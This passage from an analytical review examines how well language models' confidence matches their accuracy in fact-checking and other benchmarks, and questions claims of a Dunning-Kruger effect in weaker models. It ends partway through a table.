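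Neither certainty rate nor selective accuracy shows how many wrong verdicts a model gives in total. The study's third measure, abstention-friendly accuracy, is meant to. Because abstentions count as successes, the only failures are wrong verdicts. Their share of all claims is the certainty rate multiplied by the share of verdicts that are wrong:

abstention-friendly accuracy = 1 − certainty rate × (1 − selective accuracy)

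For o1-preview this gives 1 − 0.72 × 0.16 = 0.88, which matches the published 88%. The table shows the formula's results for three models with the fact-checker prompt and for two imaginary programs. The Llama-7B result assumes a selective accuracy of 60%.

| | Right verdicts per 100 claims | Wrong verdicts per 100 claims | Abstention-friendly accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 61 | 12 | 88 |
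| GPT-4o | 34 | 4 | 96 |
| Llama-7B | 53 | 35 | 65 |
| Always answers "False" | 59 | 41 | 59 |
| Never gives a verdict | 0 | 0 | 100 |

GPT-4o scores better than o1-preview on this measure, although it gives a verdict on far fewer claims. Switching from GPT-4o to o1-preview adds between three and four right verdicts for every extra wrong one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does. A newsroom that publishes verdicts without checking them should probably prefer GPT-4o, while one that uses the model to sort claims for human fact-checkers might prefer o1-preview.

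At November 2024 prices, checking 1,000 claims cost $88.75 with o1-preview, $2.22 with GPT-4o, and less than ten cents with Llama-7B or Mistral-7B. Qazi and colleagues therefore worry that organisations with the least money will end up with the models that are most often wrong.

### English, Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi

Four languages had enough claims to compare separately: English (1,769), Portuguese (734), Spanish (525) and Hindi (399). The certainty rates below are calculated from the study's counts and combine the three ordinary prompts.

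| Model | English (%) | Portuguese (%) | Spanish (%) | Hindi (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 79 | 82 | 68 | 45 |
| Llama-13B | 83 | 82 | 63 | 42 |
| Llama-70B | 72 | 64 | 39 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B | 72 | 59 | 49 | 21 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 62 | 51 | 45 | 27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 59 | 53 | 49 | 28 |
| GPT-4 | 48 | 27 | 22 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 57 | 41 | 32 | 30 |
| All eight | 67 | 58 | 46 | 30 |

The models were less than half as likely to give a verdict in Hindi as in English. Their selective accuracy (the share of their verdicts that were correct) differed much less. It was at most 4.3 points lower in Portuguese and Hindi than in English.

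In Portuguese, GPT-4 gave a verdict 27% of the time and was right in 81% of those cases, while Llama-7B gave one 82% of the time and was right in 63%. Out of 100 replies, GPT-4 would give about 22 right verdicts and 5 wrong ones, and Llama-7B about 52 right and 30 wrong. A reader who believed every verdict would accept about six times as many wrong ones from Llama-7B.

Qazi and colleagues see the lower certainty rates outside English as partly beneficial, because models avoid firm verdicts on unfamiliar material. That may be so, but a model's answer can also fall into the "Other" category because the model handles the language poorly. *Cross-Lingual Fact Verification*, by Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues, gives an idea of how common such failures are. The study gave three small models claims in 25 languages, along with evidence, and asked them to label each claim with one of seven English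 labels. After further training on the task, the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo failed to produce a valid label for about 20% of the claims. Many of these failures were in Georgian, Arabic, Tamil, Bengali and Hindi. Qwen 2.5, a smaller model from Alibaba, failed on less than half a percent of the claims.

Most of Mistral Nemo's failures were answers in the wrong language. These would not have mattered in the study by Qazi and colleagues, who translated the replies. But Llama 3.1 returned nothing for 111 Bengali claims. If Mistral-7B had similar trouble with Hindi, its fall from 72% to 21% would be weak evidence about its caution. A breakdown of "Other" by language would settle this, because the annotators' guidelines distinguish doubt from irrelevant replies.

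Translation is another possible source of the gap. The annotators read non-English replies in Google's English translation, and hedges don't have the same force in every language. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026), native speakers of seven languages read answers that GPT-5 mini had worded with different degrees of confidence, and rated how confident the model sounded in each answer. Hindi and Italian speakers rated the weakest wordings as more confident than English speakers did, while Japanese speakers rated the strongest ones as less confident. So a reply that sounds fairly sure to a Hindi reader could be translated with a "perhaps" and counted as a hedge. Only seven to ten people rated the answers in each language, so the size of these differences is uncertain, and nobody has measured how much they affected the certainty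 rates.

The claims also differed between languages. Fact-checkers in India and the United States check different rumours, and the Hindi ones may have been harder or more local. *Cross-Lingual Fact Verification* found no clear relationship between accuracy and how much text is available in a language. Its models did better in Polish and Indonesian than in German and Spanish, though it also used different claims for each language. *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* tested 13 newer models on multiple-choice questions about vaccines and still found gaps, with average accuracy of 86.0% in English, 83.7% in Spanish and 80.0% in Chinese.

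### Global North and Global South

Qazi and colleagues also compared 1,000 claims about the Global North, roughly the richer countries, with 1,000 about the Global South. Half the claims in each group were true and half were false. The large models gave verdicts much less often on claims about the South. According to the appendix, GPT-4o gave a verdict on 51% of the northern claims and 22% of the southern ones. The figures were 78% and 64% for o1-preview, and 96% and 87% for Llama-7B. Mistral-7B gave a verdict on 98% of both. Some of these gaps differ by a few points from those in the paper's main text.

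Selective accuracy fell by 6 to 12 points for five models, including Llama-7B and o1-preview. GPT-4o's drop of 3.9 points could be due to chance. Llama-7B was less accurate on southern claims but still judged nearly nine out of ten of them, which is the more worrying combination for anyone relying on its verdicts.

A weakness of abstention-friendly accuracy is that a model can score higher by giving fewer verdicts. GPT-3.5's verdicts were about equally accurate for both regions, but it gave only 272 on claims from the Global South, compared with 509 on claims from the Global North. Its abstention-friendly accuracy was therefore higher for the Global South.

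The study suggests that models have seen more text about the North. Language must explain some of the gap, since many southern claims are in Portuguese, Spanish or Hindi. Missing context may also contribute. When a claim named no place, the annotators could look up where the fact-checking organisation was based. One claim says that "we" are among the four countries that consume the most sugar, and the annotators assigned it to the Global South because an Argentine organisation had checked it. The models saw only the claim, which doesn't identify "we", so hedging would be appropriate.

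### What a certainty rate measures

The Dunning-Kruger comparison treats a model's certainty rate as its perceived ability and its selective accuracy as its actual ability. A model supposedly overestimates itself if its certainty rate is higher than its selective accuracy, and underestimates itself if the rate is lower. But even a model with perfectly calibrated confidence could have a certainty rate above or below its selective accuracy.

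Suppose a model checks 100 claims. Its confidence in its verdict is 95% on 50 of them and 60% on the other 50, and it is right exactly that often. If it gives a verdict only when its confidence is at least 90%, its certainty rate is 50% and its selective accuracy is 95%, so it appears underconfident. If it gives a verdict on every claim, its certainty rate is 100% and its selective accuracy is 77.5%, so it appears overconfident. Changing the threshold for giving a verdict reverses the result, even though the model's confidence in each verdict stays the same.

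Developers influence that threshold through training and users through the prompt, as Mistral-7B's results show. GPT-4o's low certainty rate could reflect either low confidence in its verdicts or caution learned in training. A researcher could distinguish the two by asking for a best guess after every hedge. If the guesses were right about half the time, the hedges were justified, but if they were right 85% of the time, the hedges were replacing useful answers. Qazi and colleagues didn't ask for such guesses.

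The results on newer claims do suggest that certainty rate reflects something about what models know. With the fact-checker prompt, the models had lower selective accuracy on 2,112 claims published after their training data ended than on claims from before September 2021. The smaller models also gave fewer definite verdicts on the newer claims, as they should if they can partly recognize the limits of their knowledge. This doesn't fit well with the view that small models can't tell when they don't know something. The comparison is imperfect because 57% of the older claims were false, compared with half of the newer ones, so a model inclined to answer "False" would do worse on the newer set anyway.

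The study also reports that models hedged more on false claims than on true ones, and compares this to "analysis paralysis" when information conflicts. It rules out data imbalance as the cause, stating that true and false claims were evenly distributed, but the main set contains 46% more false claims than true ones. Since the analysis counts each type of error as a share of all errors, a model that hedged at the same rate on both would appear to hedge more on false claims.

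One argument for still using certainty rate is that it captures what people see when they ask a chatbot about a rumour. Qazi and colleagues' reasons for not measuring confidence directly are less convincing. They say that stated confidence is poorly calibrated, but that is what a study of overconfidence should measure. They also object that token probabilities don't suit free text. This is true for the ordinary prompts, but with the fact-checker prompt each model chose a one-word label, and the probability of that label would have been informative for any model whose host reveals it.

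### Asking for a number

Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, did measure stated confidence. They had models reason about a claim without searching the web, call it true or false, and give a confidence between 0 and 1. The claims came from three collections. SciFact contains scientific claims that experts wrote from medical abstracts, and the study used 187. FELMWk contains language models' statements that require general knowledge to check. HoVER's claims combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, and the study used 190 of the hardest. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence for five models.

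| Model | SciFact | FELMWk | HoVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

These errors are large compared with GPT-4o's ECE of 0.127 on the Indian medical questions, and small samples can't account for the difference. A model that guessed whether each claim was true and always stated 90% confidence would be right about half the time and have an ECE of 0.40. On HoVER, all five models had ECEs close to 0.40 or above it.

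GPT-4o looks very different in the two studies. It hedged on more than half of the claims in 47 languages, which Qazi and colleagues interpret as underestimating itself. When it had to choose between true and false and state its confidence as a number, it was badly miscalibrated, and Wang and colleagues describe stated confidence in general as systematically overconfident. The studies used different claims, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but the contrast is a good reason not to read a low certainty rate as low confidence.

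Wang and colleagues wanted a better signal for when a fact-checking system should search the web. Their method combines two scores. The first measures how strongly the model's token probabilities favour one verdict over the other. For the second, the model explains the claim once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false, and a separate program scores how much the two explanations contradict each other. Contradictions are more likely when the model hasn't learned the relevant fact. A model that has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia will mention Canberra in both explanations, even when told to assume that the capital is Sydney.

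The combined score had a lower ECE than stated confidence for all five models on all three collections. The study describes it as having the lowest ECE in nearly all settings, but in its results for these models, that is true in 5 of 15 cases. In 9 of the other 10, the explanations score alone had a lower ECE. Token probabilities alone had a lower ECE than stated confidence in only 8 of the 15. Part of the improvement may be trivial, because any score that gives lower numbers tends to have a lower ECE when models are overconfident. But the study also reports that the combined score separated right verdicts from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, except for GPT-4o on SciFact, and lower numbers alone wouldn't achieve that.

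### A newer model, with and without web search

*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tested four versions of a fact-checking system on 95 claims about subjects such as science, history, medicine and common misconceptions. All four used OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The first answered directly, the second reasoned step by step, and the third searched the web. The fourth was an agent that could search the web and academic papers, run code, and return "uncertain" instead of a verdict.

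| Version | Right | Wrong | Uncertain | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 92 | 3 | – | 0.022 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 92 | 3 | – | 0.015 |
| Web search | 93 | 2 | – | 0.010 |
| Agent that may abstain | 87 | 2 | 6 | 0.051 |

GPT-5.4's stated confidence was close to its accuracy even without a search, but the claims were easy for it, which left little room for overconfidence. The ECE figures are also too small to rank the first three versions, because a perfectly calibrated model that was 97% sure of every verdict would have an average ECE of about 0.014 on 95 claims by chance alone.

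A model can have a low ECE and still be very confident in its wrong verdicts. This was probably true of GPT-5.4 with web search, which made two mistakes and had a Brier score of 0.0213. Two wrong verdicts given with 100% confidence would by themselves produce a score of 0.0211. Two mistakes are too few to show much about whether lower confidence generally goes with wrong verdicts.

Yang presents the option to abstain as a safety measure, but it didn't reduce the number of errors compared with plain web search. The agent abstained on six of the 95 claims, and its selective accuracy on the other 89 was 97.8%. The version with plain web search judged all 95 and got 97.9% right. Both gave two wrong verdicts. The agent's higher ECE is partly a result of the scoring, which counts "uncertain" as wrong regardless of the confidence given. Five of the six abstentions were on claims for which the agent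 had found only web pages, news or forum posts. Abstaining on such evidence is sensible, but most of the claims the agent did judge rested on the same kind of source.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined confidence in individual claims from biographies. Average confidence was 92% for the 83 claims that the evidence supported and 83% for the five it contradicted, though one of those five had a confidence of at least 90%. The AUROC for separating the two groups was 0.88, which is promising, but with only five contradicted claims, one more or one fewer confident error would change it a good deal.

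The same study found that a faulty answer key can distort such results. On a set of factual questions, the automatic marking had rejected "Hazell" because the key said "James Hazell", and one answer in the key was wrong. Correcting errors like these raised measured accuracy by four points for DeepSeek's model and three for Anthropic's Sonnet, and made both look noticeably better calibrated. Studies of claim verification can have the same problem, because fact-checkers' ratings can go out of date or depend on how the claim is read.

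### Confidence across languages

Evidence on how confidence varies between languages comes mostly from tasks other than fact-checking. Terranova and colleagues gave models the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. All four of their confidence measures were better calibrated in English than in the other six languages, and stated percentages were the worst calibrated of the four. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) studied eight model families in more than 100 languages. Models built mainly around English, such as Llama 3, were well calibrated only in English. Aya, a family designed to be multilingual, was overconfident in every language, including English. If fact-checking follows the same pattern, a stated 90% is less reliable in Hindi than in English, but none of the studies that asked models for their confidence in a verdict tested this.

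*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) comes closer because it uses the same true and false statements in eight languages. Differences between languages therefore can't come from different claims, as they could in the 47-language study. It doesn't ask models to state their confidence, but one of its methods is a version of P(True). The method it proposes compares the probability of the statement's wording after an introduction announcing a factual statement with its probability after one announcing a false statement, without asking the model for a judgement.

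Both methods separated true statements from false ones less well in Hindi and Thai than in English. For P(True), the AUROC, which measures this separation, was 0.74 in English, 0.64 in Hindi and 0.63 in Thai. For the proposed method, it was 0.78 in English, 0.58 in Hindi and 0.60 in Thai. These scores are closer to a measure of a model's accuracy than of its ability to detect when its own verdicts are wrong.

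Calibration moved in the opposite direction. The proposed method's ECE was 0.16 in English but 0.06 in Hindi and Thai. A method that gave every statement a probability of about 50% would also have a low ECE on a set where half the statements are true. Its Brier score would be about 0.25, and the proposed method's score for Hindi was 0.248. Srey and colleagues warn that weak discrimination undermines the value of good calibration. Choosing languages for automatic fact-checking by calibration error alone would favor Hindi and Thai, where the method's scores are worst at separating true claims from false ones.

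## Do weaker models show a Dunning-Kruger effect?

Weaker models usually overestimate their accuracy by more than stronger models do, mainly because they get more answers wrong while stating similar confidence. Evidence that they state higher confidence than stronger models is weak and contradictory. On medical questions, their confidence seems less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, but weaker medical knowledge alone would cause some of that difference.

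### Three claims under one name

A researcher who reports a Dunning-Kruger effect in language models may mean any of these:

- Weaker models have a larger overconfidence gap, meaning that their mean confidence exceeds their accuracy by more.
- Weaker models state higher confidence than stronger ones.
- Weaker models have worse discrimination, meaning that their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones less well.

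Any of these can be true without the others. A model with 40% accuracy and 70% confidence has a larger gap than one with 90% accuracy and 95% confidence, but it states lower confidence. In the popular version of the effect, the most ignorant person is the most certain, which is a claim about the level of confidence. Kruger and Dunning's own explanation is closer to a claim about discrimination, since they argued that people need the same skill to recognise a right answer as to produce one.

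Most studies that report the effect in models rely on the gap, including Ghosh and Panday's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?*, which used programming questions. The main evidence that weaker models state higher confidence is Omar and colleagues' comparison of 12 models on clinical questions. Evidence on discrimination comes from medical studies in which AUROC can be compared between models, and from Moran and Whiting's work on whether models have any specific information about themselves. Qazi and colleagues counted firm verdicts on statements in 47 languages instead of asking models for their confidence, so their results don't directly test any of the three claims.

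### Why a larger gap proves little

Suppose five models take the same exam, and all of them state 85% confidence in every answer.

| Accuracy (%) | Stated confidence (%) | Overconfidence gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85 | +35 |
| 60 | 85 | +25 |
| 70 | 85 | +15 |
| 80 | 85 | +5 |
| 90 | 85 | −5 |

This fits the Dunning-Kruger pattern perfectly, but all five models report the same 85% confidence regardless of their accuracy. The model with 90% accuracy looks nearly calibrated only because its accuracy happens to be close to 85%.

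Confidence doesn't have to be constant for this to happen. If it rises by b points for each extra point of accuracy, then

change in gap per point of accuracy = b − 1

and weaker models have larger gaps whenever b is less than 1. The pattern disappears only if confidence rises at least as fast as accuracy.

Moore and three co-authors gave 11 models logic puzzles from the American law school admission test and kept 86 puzzles after removing unusable replies. In the study's averages, more accurate models stated higher confidence (r = 0.65), but only by about 2.7 points for every 10 points of accuracy. The gap between confidence and accuracy was therefore far larger in the weaker models (r = −0.92). Anyone who looked only at this gap would find a very strong Dunning-Kruger effect, even though confidence rose with accuracy.

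A large gap between confidence and accuracy is still a good reason not to trust a model's stated confidence, but it doesn't show that weak models are worse than strong ones at estimating their own accuracy.

### The dispute over the human effect

Psychologists have argued about much the same problem since 2002. The 1999 study used students' test scores both to rank them by skill and to calculate how far they had misjudged themselves. The Psychologist's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* calls this "double dipping". A test score reflects luck as well as skill, so the students with the lowest scores were, on average, unlucky as well as unskilled. Bad luck on the test didn't lower their estimates of themselves, so those estimates came out too high. The top scorers were lucky on average, and their estimates came out too low. This effect, called regression to the mean, would produce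 some of the pattern even if everyone judged their own ability equally well.

Regression to the mean doesn't explain why the lowest scorers misjudged themselves so much more than the highest scorers. *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (Krueger and Mueller, 2002) adds the better-than-average effect, people's general tendency to rate themselves above average. If everyone guesses somewhere around the 65th percentile, a person at the 12th percentile is wrong by 53 points and a person at the 86th by only 21. When Krueger and Mueller repeated the original study, they found no evidence that differences in metacognitive skill explained the errors. Statistically removing either regression or the better-than-average effect also eliminated the difference in size between the top and bottom scorers' errors. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) offers an explanation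 that needs no psychological cause.

In a reply in The Psychologist, defenders of the effect object that critics focus on a small part of more than 20 years of research and cite Krueger and Mueller's complaint without the response to it. Regression also can't easily explain why a short logic lesson led the weakest students in the original study to lower their estimates of their own scores. Regression should affect students equally whether or not they had the lesson. The experiment suggests skill helps people see their mistakes, but not that a lack of insight causes most of the overestimation among the unskilled.

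McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) tested that directly in *Skill and self-knowledge*. They used 48 visual puzzles to measure the skill of 151 people. The participants then attempted another 90 puzzles, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each one. Using separate puzzles to measure skill and to calculate errors removes most of the regression to the mean.

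The results give a different answer to each of the three claims:

- People who did poorly still overestimated themselves more, but their low scores accounted for nearly all of this, not poor insight.
- They stated lower confidence than people who did well, as they should have.
- Their confidence carried less information about which answers were right. Their M-ratio, the share of the available information that confidence uses, was unrelated to skill.

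The dispute about humans only partly applies to models, because luck matters less when researchers can ask a model thousands of questions. With 6,000 questions and 75% accuracy, chance will rarely shift the score by more than about one percentage point. But a model can easily have a default level of confidence, as the five imaginary models do, and this produces the Dunning-Kruger pattern even without luck.

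### Kimi K2's 23%

Ghosh and Panday gave four models 1,500 questions from each of four standard tests, for a total of 24,000 trials. MMLU covers 57 academic and professional subjects, ARC covers school science, HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, and TriviaQA consists of factual questions without answer options. The models answered each question and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

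| Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence | Standard deviation reported | Largest standard deviation possible | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 99.5 | 16.1 | 7.1 | 0.185 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4 | 86.0 | 41.0 | 34.7 | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9 | 97.9 | 6.8 | 14.3 | 0.272 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3 | 95.7 | 9.4 | 20.3 | 0.726 |

Ghosh and Panday's evidence for a Dunning-Kruger effect comes almost entirely from Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It got fewer than a quarter of the questions right, with an average confidence of nearly 96%. They call the results "compelling evidence for Dunning-Kruger-like patterns", but the accuracy reported for Kimi K2 is very hard to believe.

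HellaSwag offers four continuations for each text, so guessing at random gets about 25% right. With 1,500 questions, a guesser would almost never score below 21%, but Kimi K2 scored 6.6%. A model can't do that badly merely by knowing nothing. Its published scores on the same tests are also far higher:

| Test | Kimi K2's accuracy in the study (%) | Published accuracy (%) | Mean confidence in the study (%) |
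|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39.3 | 89.5 | 95.4 |
| ARC | 43.6 | 95.7 | 98.1 |
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 94.6 | 91.6 |
| TriviaQA | 3.9 | 85.1 | 97.9 |

The published scores aren't fully comparable. All but the MMLU score are for the base model, those for HellaSwag and TriviaQA come from prompts with worked examples, and the ARC score covers only the harder part of that test. But these differences are unlikely to explain a drop from 95% to 7%. The most likely explanation is that the marking program failed to recognise many of Kimi K2's right answers, perhaps because the replies had an unexpected format or ended early. Cacioli had a milder form of the same problem.

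If the published scores are roughly right, Kimi K2's average accuracy was about 91% and its overconfidence gap was about 4 or 5 points, which would make it the most accurate and least overconfident of the four models. This substitution is rough, but it shows that the result depends completely on how the answers were marked.

Other models may have the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 62% on MMLU in this study, while a preview version got 90% in a published test, even with its reasoning mode off.

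The confidence figures have errors of their own. For numbers between 0 and 100 with mean m, the standard deviation can't exceed

√(m × (100 − m))

which it reaches only if every number is either 0 or 100. With a mean of 86.0, the limit is 34.7, but the paper reports 41.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5. With a mean of 99.5, the limit is 7.1, but it reports 16.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either some of the recorded ratings were outside the scale or the summary figures are wrong. Ghosh and Panday treat Claude's large standard deviation as a sign that it adjusts its confidence to the difficulty of the question, so the error affects their interpretation as well.

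The pattern disappears without Kimi K2. Of the remaining three models, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the best calibrated but second in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate of the four and stated the highest confidence, but it had the weakest correlation between confidence and being right, both for the ratings themselves (0.01) and for their ranks (0.09). If these figures are sound, they go against the claims about confidence and discrimination.

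Ghosh and Panday also liken Claude's underconfidence on HellaSwag, where it got 83% right with 74% confidence, to the humility of human experts. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on that test, with 89% right, and was overconfident.

The earlier literature makes weaker claims than Ghosh and Panday's summary suggests. *The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models* (2023) compared confidence scores from models including GPT, Claude and LLaMA. The paper says it "didn't establish a solid presence of the Dunning-Kruger effect" and describes its findings as a parallel to the effect.

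### Thirty-seven programming languages

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* tests for the effect both between models and within each one. Six models answered multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages, with 90 to 1,000 questions per language. The models ranged from Mistral-7B and Microsoft's small Phi-3 to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1.

The researchers measured confidence in two ways. They asked the model for a number between 0 and 1 with each answer, and they showed it pairs of questions and asked which one it was more confident of answering. They used Elo, the chess rating system, and a similar system, TrueSkill, to turn these choices into a score for each question. A question gains points when the model chooses it over another. They then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

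Mistral-7B and Phi-3 had large gaps between confidence and accuracy, while GPT-4o's confidence was closer to its accuracy. Within models, overconfidence was greatest in rare programming languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon, where accuracy was low. In Python and JavaScript, the models were better calibrated or even underconfident. This pattern was less clear in Mistral-7B and Phi-3, which did poorly and were overconfident in general.

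These results suggest that the gap is larger where accuracy is low, but the statistics behind them have problems. The paper reports a correlation of 0.775 between "overestimation" and accuracy across the 37 languages, with a p-value of about 0.00000002. It gives the same two figures for the six models. With only six models, a correlation of 0.775 would have a p-value of about 0.07, so the figures for the models were probably copied from the language results.

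Overestimation is the stated number minus the score from the pairwise choices, so it isn't the overconfidence gap either. It is also positively correlated with accuracy, and the paper concludes at that point that overestimation is greater in models and languages that do better, which is the opposite of its main claim. Further tests in the paper use the same quantity, including one that found a correlation of 0.921 for models trained on a single language, so they can't show that weaker performance goes with more overconfidence.

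The pairwise scores are also a poor way to compare models. Any model, good or bad, has to rank some questions above others, so its average score will tend to fall near the middle of the scale. If that average is 0.5, a model with 40% accuracy will look overconfident by 10 points and one with 90% accuracy will look underconfident by 40. The paper suggests that strong models may become underconfident because their accuracy rises above their pairwise score, but this could happen regardless of how confident the models are.

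Only the simple comparison of stated confidence with accuracy remains. A model that states similar confidence in its Python and COBOL answers but knows much less COBOL will be more overconfident in COBOL. The researchers leave open whether the pattern has a cognitive or a purely statistical cause.

### Hard questions and easy ones

Moore and co-authors offer a simpler account of the pattern within models, which is that confidence varies much less than accuracy from test to test. Across six sets of questions, the 11 models they tested averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. The models were overconfident on the hard law school logic puzzles, where they averaged 84% confidence and 59% accuracy. They were underconfident on easier reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, where they averaged 82% confidence and 94% accuracy.

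The tests differ in many ways besides difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. Each question gives a person's sex and current age, and the model predicts their age at death. The model also gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the actual probability from American life tables rather than individual outcomes, so luck doesn't affect the accuracy figure and regression to the mean in the narrow sense can't explain the results.

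When a prediction had to be within one year to count as correct, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the actual probability was 9.6%. Within 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. The task, the information and the models were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence for a hard-easy effect. It suggests that a model can be overconfident in its weak subjects because its confidence falls more slowly than its accuracy, without being unusually bad at judging its own accuracy there.

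LifeEval also shows large differences in overconfidence that accuracy can't explain. Even a perfect predictor would average only 56.8% accuracy, and ten of the 11 models scored between 53% and 55%. Yet Claude Haiku 3 scored 53.0% with 79.8% confidence, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 54.0% with 49.8% confidence.

The models' training may explain part of the effect. The researchers calculated how much overconfidence grew as the questions became harder, on a scale where 0 means that confidence fell as much as accuracy did and 1 means roughly that confidence didn't change. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the six ordinary chat models averaged 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its confidence was nearly the same whether its answer had to be within one year of the correct date or within 20.

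Some of the reasoning models may have benefited from memorising life tables. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to use specific figures from the tables in more than 70% of their answers. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 almost never did, and they still scored 0.18 and 0.33, so memorisation is unlikely to fully explain the reasoning models' advantage.

The "AI Dunning-Kruger effect" in MedQ-Deg, the benchmark of damaged medical images, is also better called the hard-easy effect. The damage makes the questions harder but doesn't change the model's skill, so the comparison isn't between a weaker and a stronger performer.

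*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two further studies that compare models with people. Wen and colleagues found that larger models showed the human hard-easy pattern, while smaller ones were overconfident on easy questions too. Sun and colleagues found that models became more biased as they became less certain, whereas people became less biased. Wen's result for smaller models fits Moore's data on Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of the 11 models with a known size. It was overconfident on the SAT reading questions and on a set of easy science questions, while nearly every other model was underconfident. On the science questions, however, it was almost exactly as confident as the larger Llama-3.1-70B (94.5% and 94.7%) but less accurate (91% and 95%).

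Harder tests also change how people rank themselves against others, which makes comparisons with the 1999 study difficult. Moore and Healy reviewed evidence that people overestimate their own scores on hard tasks but believe they did worse than others, and that both errors reverse on easy tasks. A model's confidence in its answers corresponds only to an estimate of its own score, so a hard-easy effect in models doesn't show how they would rank themselves.

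### Do weaker models state higher confidence?

A shared default level of confidence couldn't explain weaker models stating higher confidence than stronger ones. Omar and colleagues' data suggest that weaker models do this, but the pattern could easily be due to chance.

The 11 models tested by Moore and co-authors don't show the same pattern. The study's averages give these correlations across models:

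| Question set | Mean accuracy (%) | Correlation of confidence with accuracy | Correlation of gap with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school logic puzzles | 58.6 | +0.65 | −0.92 |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 82.0 | +0.43 | −0.50 |
| SAT reading | 94.4 | +0.29 | −0.36 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 96.2 | −0.15 | −0.53 |

The gap was larger in weaker models on all four sets, but weaker models stated higher confidence only on the science questions, and only very slightly. With 11 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.6 in either direction to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Of the correlations between confidence and accuracy, only the one for the logic puzzles is that strong, and there the stronger models stated higher confidence. Even that correlation deserves some caution, because it mostly reflects a difference between two groups, four models that got at least 95% of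 the puzzles right and seven that got less than half.

A model's confidence depends at least partly on tendencies that carry over from one test to another. In Moran and Whiting's study, models that were more likely than others to say they could answer the questions on one test tended to be so on other tests as well (the median correlation was about 0.5). Google's Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident. If a developer's training determines how confident its models usually are, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across a few models may be positive or negative depending on which developers are included.

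### Do weaker models tell right from wrong less well?

A difference in discrimination between weak and strong models would come closest to Kruger and Dunning's explanation. But Moran and Whiting's results suggest that even strong models may have little ability to judge what they can answer, in which case weak models could not be much worse at it. Moran and Whiting compared each pair of models on the questions that one said it could answer and the other said it couldn't. If these self-assessments were accurate, the model that said yes should have done better.

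Differences in confidence between models were hardly ever related to differences in performance. The correlation between the two was 0.037 on general-knowledge questions and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics, and even these small correlations disappeared among models of similar accuracy. One set of mathematics problems was an exception, but there the reasoning models had often solved the problem before reporting whether they could solve it. Among pairs of reasoning models, the correlation was not significant.

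On the general-knowledge questions, the models' shared sense of difficulty accounted for about 55% of the variation in their yes-or-no judgements. It predicted fairly well which questions the models got wrong (r = 0.59), but much less well where they disagreed with each other (r = 0.23).

The average judgement of all the models usually predicted one model's results better than that model's own judgement did. Moran and Whiting asked selected models the same confidence question 20 times and used the share of yes answers to predict whether each model would be right. For GPT-4o on mathematics, this share had an AUROC of 0.63, while the average of all the models' single judgements had an AUROC of 0.74. The average did better in six of seven such comparisons, and the seventh was practically a tie.

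A Dunning-Kruger pattern could appear even if weak models are no worse than strong ones at assessing themselves. Suppose a strong and a weak model both predict whether they will answer a question correctly based on how hard it looks for models in general. Both will predict success on a question of medium difficulty, but the weak model will answer incorrectly more often. The strong model's predictions will be more accurate only because the shared estimate happens to fit its ability better. However, Moran and Whiting asked for judgements before the models answered, and confidence given after an answer may contain more information.

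Medical studies that collected confidence along with the answer find better discrimination in stronger models. In the reanalysis of the MetaMedQA benchmark, the much more accurate gpt-5.5 had an AUROC of 0.82, against 0.58 for gpt-4.1-nano. In Omar and colleagues' comparison of 12 models, the more accurate a model was, the more its average confidence on right answers tended to exceed its average confidence on wrong ones (r = 0.68, P ≈ 0.015). Their data support this pattern better than the claim that weaker models state higher confidence, although the evidence is weakened because several of the models come from the same families.

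However, AUROC alone can't show that the stronger models are better at telling when they are guessing. Suppose a model has either learned the correct answer to a four-option question or guesses at random, and its confidence is always high in the first case and low in the second.

| Answers known out of 100 | Lucky guesses | Accuracy (%) | AUROC |
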